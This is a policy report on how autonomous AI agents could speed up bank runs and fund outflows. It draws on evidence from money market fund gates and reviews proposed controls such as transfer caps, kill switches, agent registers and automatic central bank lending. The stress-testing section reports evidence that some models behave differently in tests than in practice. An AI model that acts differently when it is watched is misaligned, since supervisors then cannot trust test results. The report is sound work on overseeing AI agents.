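A gate is a temporary stop or limit on withdrawals. The SEC approved gates for prime money market funds in 2014, and the rule took effect in 2016. If the assets a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total assets, the fund could stop withdrawals for up to ten business days or charge a fee of up to 2% on them. The SEC's chair expected this to reduce the risk of runs, but Commissioner Kara Stein predicted that investors would rush to withdraw before a gate was imposed.

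When a fund pays redemptions from assets it can turn into cash within a week, each withdrawal brings the gate closer for the remaining investors. A fund with $10 billion, including $4.2 billion in these assets, can pay out about $1.7 billion, or 17% of its total assets, before it reaches the 30% line. A fund that starts with 35% in these assets reaches the line after redemptions of only 7% of its total assets.

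Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, tested whether investors behaved as Stein had predicted. They followed prime funds for institutions every day from February 6 to March 20, 2020, and treated March 9 as the start of the crisis. In simplified form, they estimated

daily flow = a × crisis + b × liquidity + c × (crisis × liquidity) + other fund characteristics

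where liquidity is the fund's share of weekly liquid assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. Before the crisis, investors ignored it. During the crisis, c was about 0.14, so a fund with 6.5 percentage points less liquidity lost about an extra 0.9% of its assets every day. That was a third of the average daily outflow. The response was also a third stronger in funds below 40% than in funds above 50%.

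Investors might have avoided funds that were short of cash even without a gate, but two tests provide strong evidence that the gate caused the difference between funds. The first test used the share of assets that a fund can turn into cash within a day, which funds also publish. No gate depended on that figure, and it didn't predict outflows, though an investor worried about cash should care about it at least as much as the figure tied to the gate. The second test used the 2008 run, before gates existed, when the estimate of c was only 0.02 and outflows didn't accelerate near 30%.

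The gate rule may not have made the 2020 run bigger overall. Institutional prime funds lost about 30% of their assets within two weeks both in 2008, before the rule existed, and in 2020, so the rule may mostly have changed which funds investors left first. It still failed to prevent a run, though no fund imposed a gate or a fee. Only one fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30%, the level at which the rule allowed those measures. Investors kept withdrawing from that fund, and in July it decided to close.

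The rule also made the funds' cash less useful. The SEC later wrote, in a passage quoted by Crane Data, that linking gates to liquidity had affected managers' willingness to use the liquidity they had. A manager who uses cash to pay redemptions moves the fund closer to the point where it can impose a gate, which frightens the remaining investors.

In July 2023, the SEC (2023) abolished these gates and the link between fees and weekly liquidity. Institutional prime funds must now usually charge a fee when net redemptions exceed 5% of assets in a day, according to K&L Gates' *Out With the Old in With the New* (2023). This threshold is also announced in advance, but the fee falls on investors who redeem that day, whereas a gate trapped those who stayed. An investor who sees a rush coming can still avoid the fee by leaving a day early. Funds that are closing permanently can still stop redemptions,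 as Mondaq notes.

### How fast bank safety nets act

Deposit insurance is in place before a run starts, but it covers little of the cash that companies keep in banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, its insured customers could get their money by Monday. Its uninsured customers had to wait until Sunday evening, three days after the run began, for the government to decide whether to protect them.

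A bank can usually borrow from the central bank the same day if it has already pledged collateral. Otherwise it must first transfer its securities or have its loans valued, which can take days or weeks, and Silicon Valley Bank had about one day.

New lending schemes take longer still. In 2020, the Federal Reserve announced support for money market funds on March 18, nine days after the run began, and started lending on March 23. By then investors had withdrawn $96 billion from institutional prime funds. But the lending worked. Li and colleagues found that daily flows improved by about 1.5 percentage points on average over the next two weeks, and that similar offshore funds, which couldn't use the scheme, recovered more slowly.

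Stopping withdrawals works at once, but somebody has to decide to do it. California's regulator didn't close Silicon Valley Bank until the morning after the run began. Closing a bank also freezes its customers' payrolls and may alarm depositors elsewhere. Stein similarly worried that gates could spread a run from one fund to the whole system. The United States dealt with that problem in March 1933 by closing every bank in the country for about a week.

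| Brake | Time from the start of trouble | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-mini futures, 2010 | Immediate once triggered | Software |
| Market-wide halts, 2020 | Almost immediate for shares, about a minute for futures | Software for shares, staff for futures |
| Closure of Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | About a day | State regulator |
| Guarantee of its uninsured deposits, 2023 | About three days | Federal government |
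| Lending to support money market funds, 2020 | Nine days to announce, 14 to start | Federal Reserve |

If agents withdrew a third of a bank's deposits in ten minutes, only automatic safeguards would act in time, and those protect markets, not banks. Even a one-minute delay like the one in futures trading would let a tenth of the withdrawals through. Banks also can't simply copy the exchanges, because a trading halt stops buyers and sellers equally and carries little stigma, while suspending withdrawals signals to every depositor that the bank may be in trouble.

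### When software can calculate the limit

Researchers don't appear to have tested how AI agents respond to a gate or a circuit breaker, so any answer has to be inferred from what people did. In March 2020, cash managers were already watching the 30% liquidity threshold closely. Li and colleagues quote the asset manager BlackRock, which called the liquidity ratio an "amber flashing light" for investors, and the president of Crane Data, who said the threshold had become the most important figure institutions tracked.

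An agent could track it better by calculating each day, for every fund its owner uses, how many redemptions would bring the fund to its limit. Different AI models often disagree about how risky a bank is, but they should all get 17% for the fund in the example, because the calculation is just arithmetic. An announced limit could therefore make agents act alike even if they run on different models, and using a wider range of models wouldn't do much to prevent that.

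The agents would probably leave before the fund reached its limit. As with a deposit in a shaky bank, leaving costs very little compared with the possible loss. If a company's fund might charge a 2% fee, moving to a government fund that yields 0.3 percentage points less is worthwhile if the chance of the fee that week is above about 0.3%. If many agents do this calculation, they will start to leave while the fund is still well above its limit, and any agent that expects this has a reason to leave even earlier.

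Better calculation could also make some agents stay. Li and colleagues describe institutional investors, including corporate treasurers, as unwilling to accept any delay in getting their money. An agent with a good cash forecast might work out that its company won't need its $20 million for a month, so a ten-day gate would do the company little harm and stop other investors from draining the fund. This is how suspending withdrawals prevents a run in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Whether the agent stays depends on its instructions, and a treasurer who hates surprises may well tell it never to risk a gate.

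A regulator could keep the trigger secret or base it on something investors can't observe, as the futures exchange did in 2010. Agents would then have to guess the trigger, and if their guesses differed, they would leave at different times. But a fund that might close its gate at any moment could lose cautious investors even on an ordinary day, so a hidden trigger probably suits a pause of a few seconds better than a ten-day gate.

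## What regulators propose for AI agents

Most official statements about AI agents and runs are warnings or research plans. None of those described below had become a binding rule by early December 2026, so agents operate under older rules that either apply to all software or aren't specific to software.

| Date | Who | What they did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | US House subcommittee | Discussed runs at machine speed | Warning |
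| April 2026 | Bank of England | Told Parliament it was testing for herding | Research plan |
| June 2026 | Financial Stability Board | Published draft practices for firms using AI | Consultation |
| June 2026 | Sarah Breeden, Bank of England | Raised the idea of market-wide guardrails | Research question |
| November 2026 | Michael Barr, Federal Reserve | Called for consent checks and technical limits | Personal recommendation |
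| November 2026 | Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | Called for safeguards that grow with agents' authority | Official assessment |

### What the Bank of England has said

The most specific ideas for markets come from *Agents of change*, a speech by Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, at a European Central Bank forum. Breeden said that simulated markets could help explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere. Breeden didn't recommend either measure.

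The guardrails Breeden described are for a meltdown caused by faulty AI models. But agents could also speed up movements of deposits and investments while working as intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) acknowledged this in November. If a market-wide stop required evidence of a fault, it might never take effect in a run where every agent made a sensible decision for its owner.

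The Bank of England described its research in an April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. The letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, says that the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets because the risks could grow rapidly. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the tests will focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off. Breeden's speech describes the danger as agents responding similarly to the same triggers, which suggests that the Bank uses "herding" to cover both agents that copy each other and agents that act alike independently. A test that looked only for copying would miss the second group.

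In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents said they used agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% said they used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% said they used agents with broad autonomy. The FPC wants safeguards to increase with agents' autonomy. That is sensible for a single firm, but a fire sale depends on how much the agents sell together. Many tightly restricted agents that are all allowed to sell the same bond could do more damage than one agent with broad autonomy.

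Britain has one binding power that could apply to AI suppliers, its critical third parties regime, which covers companies that provide key infrastructure to the financial system. In April, the Treasury Committee's chair complained that these powers were "sitting unused". The government expected to choose the first companies in 2026 but wouldn't reveal which ones it was considering. Regulating an AI supplier this way might make an outage less likely, but it wouldn't obviously help if the supplier's model worked properly and advised all its customers to leave the same bank.

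### Warnings in the United States and international guidance

In February 2025, Barr warned that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on similar trading strategies, according to RegReport's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025). By November 2026, he was also warning of bank runs that could unfold within minutes.

Federal Reserve Governor Barr proposed that banks verify an agent's identity and the customer's explicit consent to each action, and that technical controls limit what agents can do. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) notes that he was giving his own views and announced no regulation. 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026) reports that he also wanted agents to follow constraints based on both rules and values.

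Members of Congress had discussed the same danger at a hearing in December 2025. Representative Bill Foster warned of runs at "the speed of AI rather than the speed of Internet gossip". The economist Simon Johnson said deposits would leave within seconds once AI agents detected a weakness. Both statements come from Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-generated summary that may contain errors. Johnson wanted regulators to study the effects of agents before relaxing capital or leverage rules for large banks. Johnson's figure of seconds and Barr's of minutes are predictions rather than measurements. For comparison, customers of Silicon Valley Bank took a day to request a quarter of its deposits.

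The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from major economies, opened a consultation on responsible AI use in June. It "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards, including against risks from agents, according to FeedBagel's *FSB calls for safeguards on autonomous AI agents in financial sector*. The 12 proposed practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The FSB's recommendations aren't legally binding. They also mostly concern how a firm manages its own AI, so, like brokers' order limits, they don't address the risk of many firms selling at once.

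*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, by Cecchetti and colleagues, examines how AI's properties interact with existing sources of systemic risk and what this means for regulation. It draws on their 2025 report for scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system.

### Nine possible controls

Officials have raised some of the controls below only in general terms, and others come from academics or follow from the evidence on runs.

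| Control | Who would operate it | Link it would weaken | Who has raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for each action | Banks | Fast authority to act | Barr |
| Identification or registration | Banks, payment networks or a public agency | None directly | Barr, FPC |
| Transfer caps and delays | Banks | Fast authority to act | Barr, as "technical limits" |
| Staggered execution | Vendors of agents | Fast authority to act | – |
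| Model diversity | Companies and supervisors | Similar decisions | – |
| Stress tests with agents | Central banks | None directly | Breeden |
| Market-wide stop | Exchanges or regulators | Fast authority to act | Breeden |
| Public aims in agents' objectives | Developers, under supervision | Similar decisions | Breeden |
| Automatic emergency lending | Central banks | Losses that cause more withdrawals | Danielsson |

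None of these proposals would prevent AI agents from receiving the same signal. A regulator could do that only by restricting news about banks, which would also hide real problems.

### Knowing which agent is acting

A consent check would stop an agent from emptying an account against its owner's wishes. It would do less to prevent a run, because frightened customers would consent. A company might also have consented in advance by authorising its treasury agent to withdraw from any bank whose rating falls below a minimum. If regulators didn't accept such standing instructions, somebody would have to approve every routine sweep, and companies would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

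The FPC says that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) explores one way to record this, a register of agents. To be useful against runs, the register would also need to include each agent's underlying model, how much money the agent can move without approval, and any fixed rules that trigger a withdrawal. A supervisor could then add up the deposits at each bank that are controlled by agents running on the same model.

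Keeping such a register accurate would be expensive, because vendors change models often and companies change their limits. It would also miss agents that log in with a customer's password. Publishing it could make runs more likely, because agents that can look up how many others use their model have more reason to act on a doubt, as in the example with ninety depositors. For this reason, the details about models are probably safer with supervisors than in a public database.

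### Caps and delays

The example bank from the start of the report fails if it loses more than $34 million in deposits. Suppose agents control $45 million of its uninsured company deposits. Without a cap, they could withdraw all $45 million at once. If the bank lets agents move only 10% of each account's opening balance per day, $4.5 million leaves daily and the bank doesn't fail until the eighth day. It can cover the first two days of withdrawals from its $10 million in cash, which gives it time to borrow.

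The cap would also apply to ordinary payments, so a company with $20 million in the bank couldn't make a $5 million payroll tomorrow. The bank could exempt payments to staff and suppliers and cap only transfers to the company's accounts elsewhere. A treasurer might then get money out by paying suppliers months early, but that would move much less than closing the account.

Agents might also respond to a cap by withdrawing sooner, as investors did when money market funds neared the point where they could restrict withdrawals. Without a cap, an agent can keep $10 million in a bank that might fail while it waits for better evidence. If a cap makes withdrawing the money take ten days, the agent has to start on weaker evidence. If the cap covers only agents, treasurers can move the rest by hand. At best, such a cap would slow runs to their speed in 2023, which was already too fast for Silicon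 Valley Bank to survive.

The bank could instead delay every large agent transfer by four hours and let the agent cancel it during that time. All $45 million could still leave afterward, but the bank would know how much to expect and could start borrowing. If a forged announcement had caused the withdrawals, most of the agents might cancel them. However, urgent payments would arrive late, and in a real failure the delay would stop some depositors from getting their money out in time. If only one bank adopted the delay, it would probably lose customers to other banks.

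### Staggered execution

Vendors could spread their customers' withdrawals over time. If the $45 million left evenly over 72 hours instead of at once, only $7.5 million would have gone after 12 hours. The bank could pay that from cash and would survive if somebody disproved the rumour by then. If nobody did, it would fail after about 54 hours.

If a vendor staggered its customers' withdrawals, those at the back of the queue would bear the risk. Assigning places at random would give each customer the same chance of a bad one, but a customer who ended up last could reasonably ask why its agent had waited while others got their money out. A rival vendor could advertise immediate withdrawals, so staggering would probably last only if regulators required it of every vendor. It would also have to go unnoticed by outsiders, because other depositors who saw the first withdrawals would know that more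 were coming, as other investors did in 1987 when they saw portfolio insurers' unfinished sales.

The basis of a trading schedule matters as much as its length. The selling algorithm of 2010 tied its pace to trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose. A schedule based on time would have avoided this problem, although it might still have sold when there were few buyers.

### More varied models

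Dividing deposits among several models can lower the risk. Suppose three models each control $15 million of the $45 million in the example with ninety depositors, and each wrongly recommends withdrawal on 10% of days. Any two control only $30 million, so the bank fails only if all three recommend withdrawal. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of failure is 0.1% each day, compared with 10% if a single model controls all the deposits.

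The benefit is much smaller if the models make the same mistakes. If half of each model's mistakes come from false headlines that fool all three, the chance of failure is still about 5%. A rule that counts suppliers could therefore overstate the protection from using several models. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, models from three developers sold on the same false headline, so the chance of failure in a scare may be closer to 5% than to one in a thousand.

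Requiring different models would also force some companies to use one they think is worse. A supervisor could instead require a bank to hold more cash if one model controls a large share of its uninsured deposits. Companies could then still choose their own model, but the bank would have to hold cash against a concentration it didn't create and couldn't measure without information from vendors or a register.

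### Stress tests with the agents themselves

The Bank of England has run exercises in which financial firms responded over several rounds as they learned what others were doing, and Breeden thinks AI should transform that work. A similar test for treasury agents would give them their real instructions and limits, along with an invented report about a bank. Supervisors could see how much money the agents tried to withdraw, then repeat the test with a correction issued an hour after the report. The test would require companies to share confidential instructions and somebody to build a realistic payment system in which the agents couldn't move real money.

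A good result would need cautious interpretation. If 100 independent tests produce no run, the true chance of a run could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%. More tests would narrow that range only if the agents behaved in tests as they do in practice, and Breeden cites evidence that some models don't. The result might also no longer hold after a vendor updates the model. Models that did well in one of FRAIL's games did badly in another.

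VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability*, a column by Danielsson, suggests giving authorities AI systems that connect directly to those of financial institutions. A supervisor could then ask agents what they would do if a particular bank's rating fell. But if 1,000 agents got an urgent inquiry about the same bank, some might take it as bad news and withdraw funds. To avoid this, supervisors would have to ask about many banks regularly, or use copies of the agents that can't pass on what they learn.

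### A stop for the whole market

A regulator could stop all trading, as existing circuit breakers do, or stop only trading by AI agents. Whether stopping only the agents helps depends on who is buying.

Suppose that in a falling market, investors try to sell $100 million of shares a minute, with AI agents placing $50 million of those orders, and others offer to buy $80 million.

| Buy orders from AI agents | Orders to sell after the stop | Orders to buy after the stop | Result |
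|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $50 million | $60 million | More buyers than sellers |
| $60 million | $50 million | $20 million | Shortage of buyers grows from $20 million to $30 million |

Stopping AI agents from trading makes a price fall worse if it removes more buyers than sellers. Regulators couldn't tell whether this would happen just by watching agents' sales, so they would also need to see agents' buy orders almost immediately. The risk to liquidity exists even without a stop. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could threaten liquidity provision (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

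The stop could also interrupt hedges. An agent might have bought $10 million of shares and be about to sell futures to offset a fall in their price. If the stop takes effect before it sells the futures and the shares fall 3%, the firm using the agent loses $300,000 that the hedge would have covered. Exemptions for hedgers and for traders who keep offering to buy would help, but traders would have an incentive to label ordinary sales as hedges. Regulators would have to check those labels before an emergency because they wouldn't have time during one.

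Having the developer switch off one faulty model would be more targeted than stopping every agent. It could prevent further orders caused by the fault, but it would also disable treasury agents that companies use for payroll, and any buyers that run on the same model. A developer might hesitate to cut off thousands of customers over a suspected error. The regulator would need to decide in advance who can order the shutdown and how companies would make essential payments afterwards.

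### Agents that consider other people's losses

Breeden's idea of including public aims in agents' objectives would address the decision to run itself. Suppose a company has $1 million in the example bank, which has already used up its cash. To pay the company, the bank has to sell $1.33 million of loans at a loss of about $333,000. The company earns $96 in extra interest by staying another week and would lose $100,000 if the bank failed. An agent could give a weight w to the loss its withdrawal causes and stay if

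chance of failure × $100,000 < $96 + w × $333,000

With w at zero, the agent leaves if the chance of failure that week is above about 0.1%. That threshold rises to 3.4% if w is 1%, and to 33% if w is 10%. Even a small weight could prevent many runs, but few treasurers would willingly keep payroll money in a bank with a one-in-three chance of failing within a week.

The owner would bear the risk while other depositors got much of the benefit, so companies would prefer agents without this weight unless the law required it for everyone. Supervisors would then have to verify that agents had it, which is difficult if an agent's behavior drifts from its stated objective, a danger Breeden mentions. Agents with this weight might also keep money in badly run banks, which would weaken the discipline that uninsured depositors provide.

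A milder rule, which might be easier to accept, would require an agent to check a frightening headline against a second source before moving more money than its owner needs that day. The check would do the company little harm when the headline was false, and it would address a mistake that LLMs have made in experiments. It wouldn't stop agents from withdrawing money from a bank that was really in trouble, and a false story repeated by several news sites might pass the check.

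### Lending that starts automatically

Danielsson's column also proposes emergency lending that starts automatically. Suppose the central bank has already valued the example bank's loans and agreed to lend 80 cents against each dollar of them. If agents withdraw $45 million, the example bank pays $10 million from cash and borrows $35 million against about $44 million of loans. It sells nothing at a loss and remains solvent. The central bank doesn't need to know whether agents or people made the withdrawals.

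This control weakens the last link, so it would work even if the agents received the same signal, agreed and acted immediately. Unlike a cap, it gives depositors no reason to rush. It could also lead agents to stay, if they factor in the promised loan and predict that it will arrive.

The main danger is lending automatically to a bank that deserves to fail. If the pledged loans turn out to be worth 70 cents on the dollar, they would recover about $31 million of the $35 million the central bank lent. Banks might also take more risk or keep less cash if they expected the central bank to lend to them. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that AI helps private firms optimise against regulations, so a bank's AI might find the most risk the bank could take and still qualify for support. Lending less against doubtful loans would reduce this problem, but only if the central bank had valued them correctly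 beforehand. The arrangement would also have to work at weekends once agents could move large sums then.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

Some people think AI needs no special rules for financial stability. Danielsson disputes this view in *AI and stability*, summarising it as the belief that AI is another in a long line of innovations, poses no new kind of threat and can be handled as business as usual. The case for the view is stronger than that summary suggests, because deposit insurance works whether a person or an agent would have withdrawn the money, and limits on borrowing help whatever makes investors sell. At the House hearing, witnesses wanted capital rules to work alongside supervision, liquidity rules, deposit insurance and plans for failed banks.

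The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' bond markets. As these funds cut their positions, they contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. Rules on borrowing could make such selling less severe without anyone having to establish what role AI played.

Rules that apply only to AI agents also need to define them, and any definition leaves gaps. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes agentic AI as systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks at machine speed with limited human oversight. The algorithm that sold futures in 2010 would probably fall outside that definition because it didn't plan anything. A treasury system whose recommendations a person approves in nine seconds, as in J.P. Morgan's story, might also fall outside it.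 A company could therefore escape the rule by adding a quick approval step, which wouldn't slow a run much.

A rule can apply to every technology and still rely on assumptions about how fast people act. International liquidity standards require large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. A bank could meet that standard and still fail on the first morning if AI agents withdrew most of the money before it could sell or pledge the assets. Regulators could fix this without mentioning AI by requiring banks to show how much cash they can raise in an hour, a day and a weekend.

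Other problems are harder to solve with neutral rules. Breeden said that existing frameworks weren't built for autonomous agents and that consent, disputes and liability for mistaken transactions may need new arrangements. Britain's Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. Existing liquidity rules treat a bank whose corporate depositors decide separately the same as one whose depositors all rely on the same AI model. To treat those banks differently, a supervisor would need data on models and permissions that banks don't have to collect.
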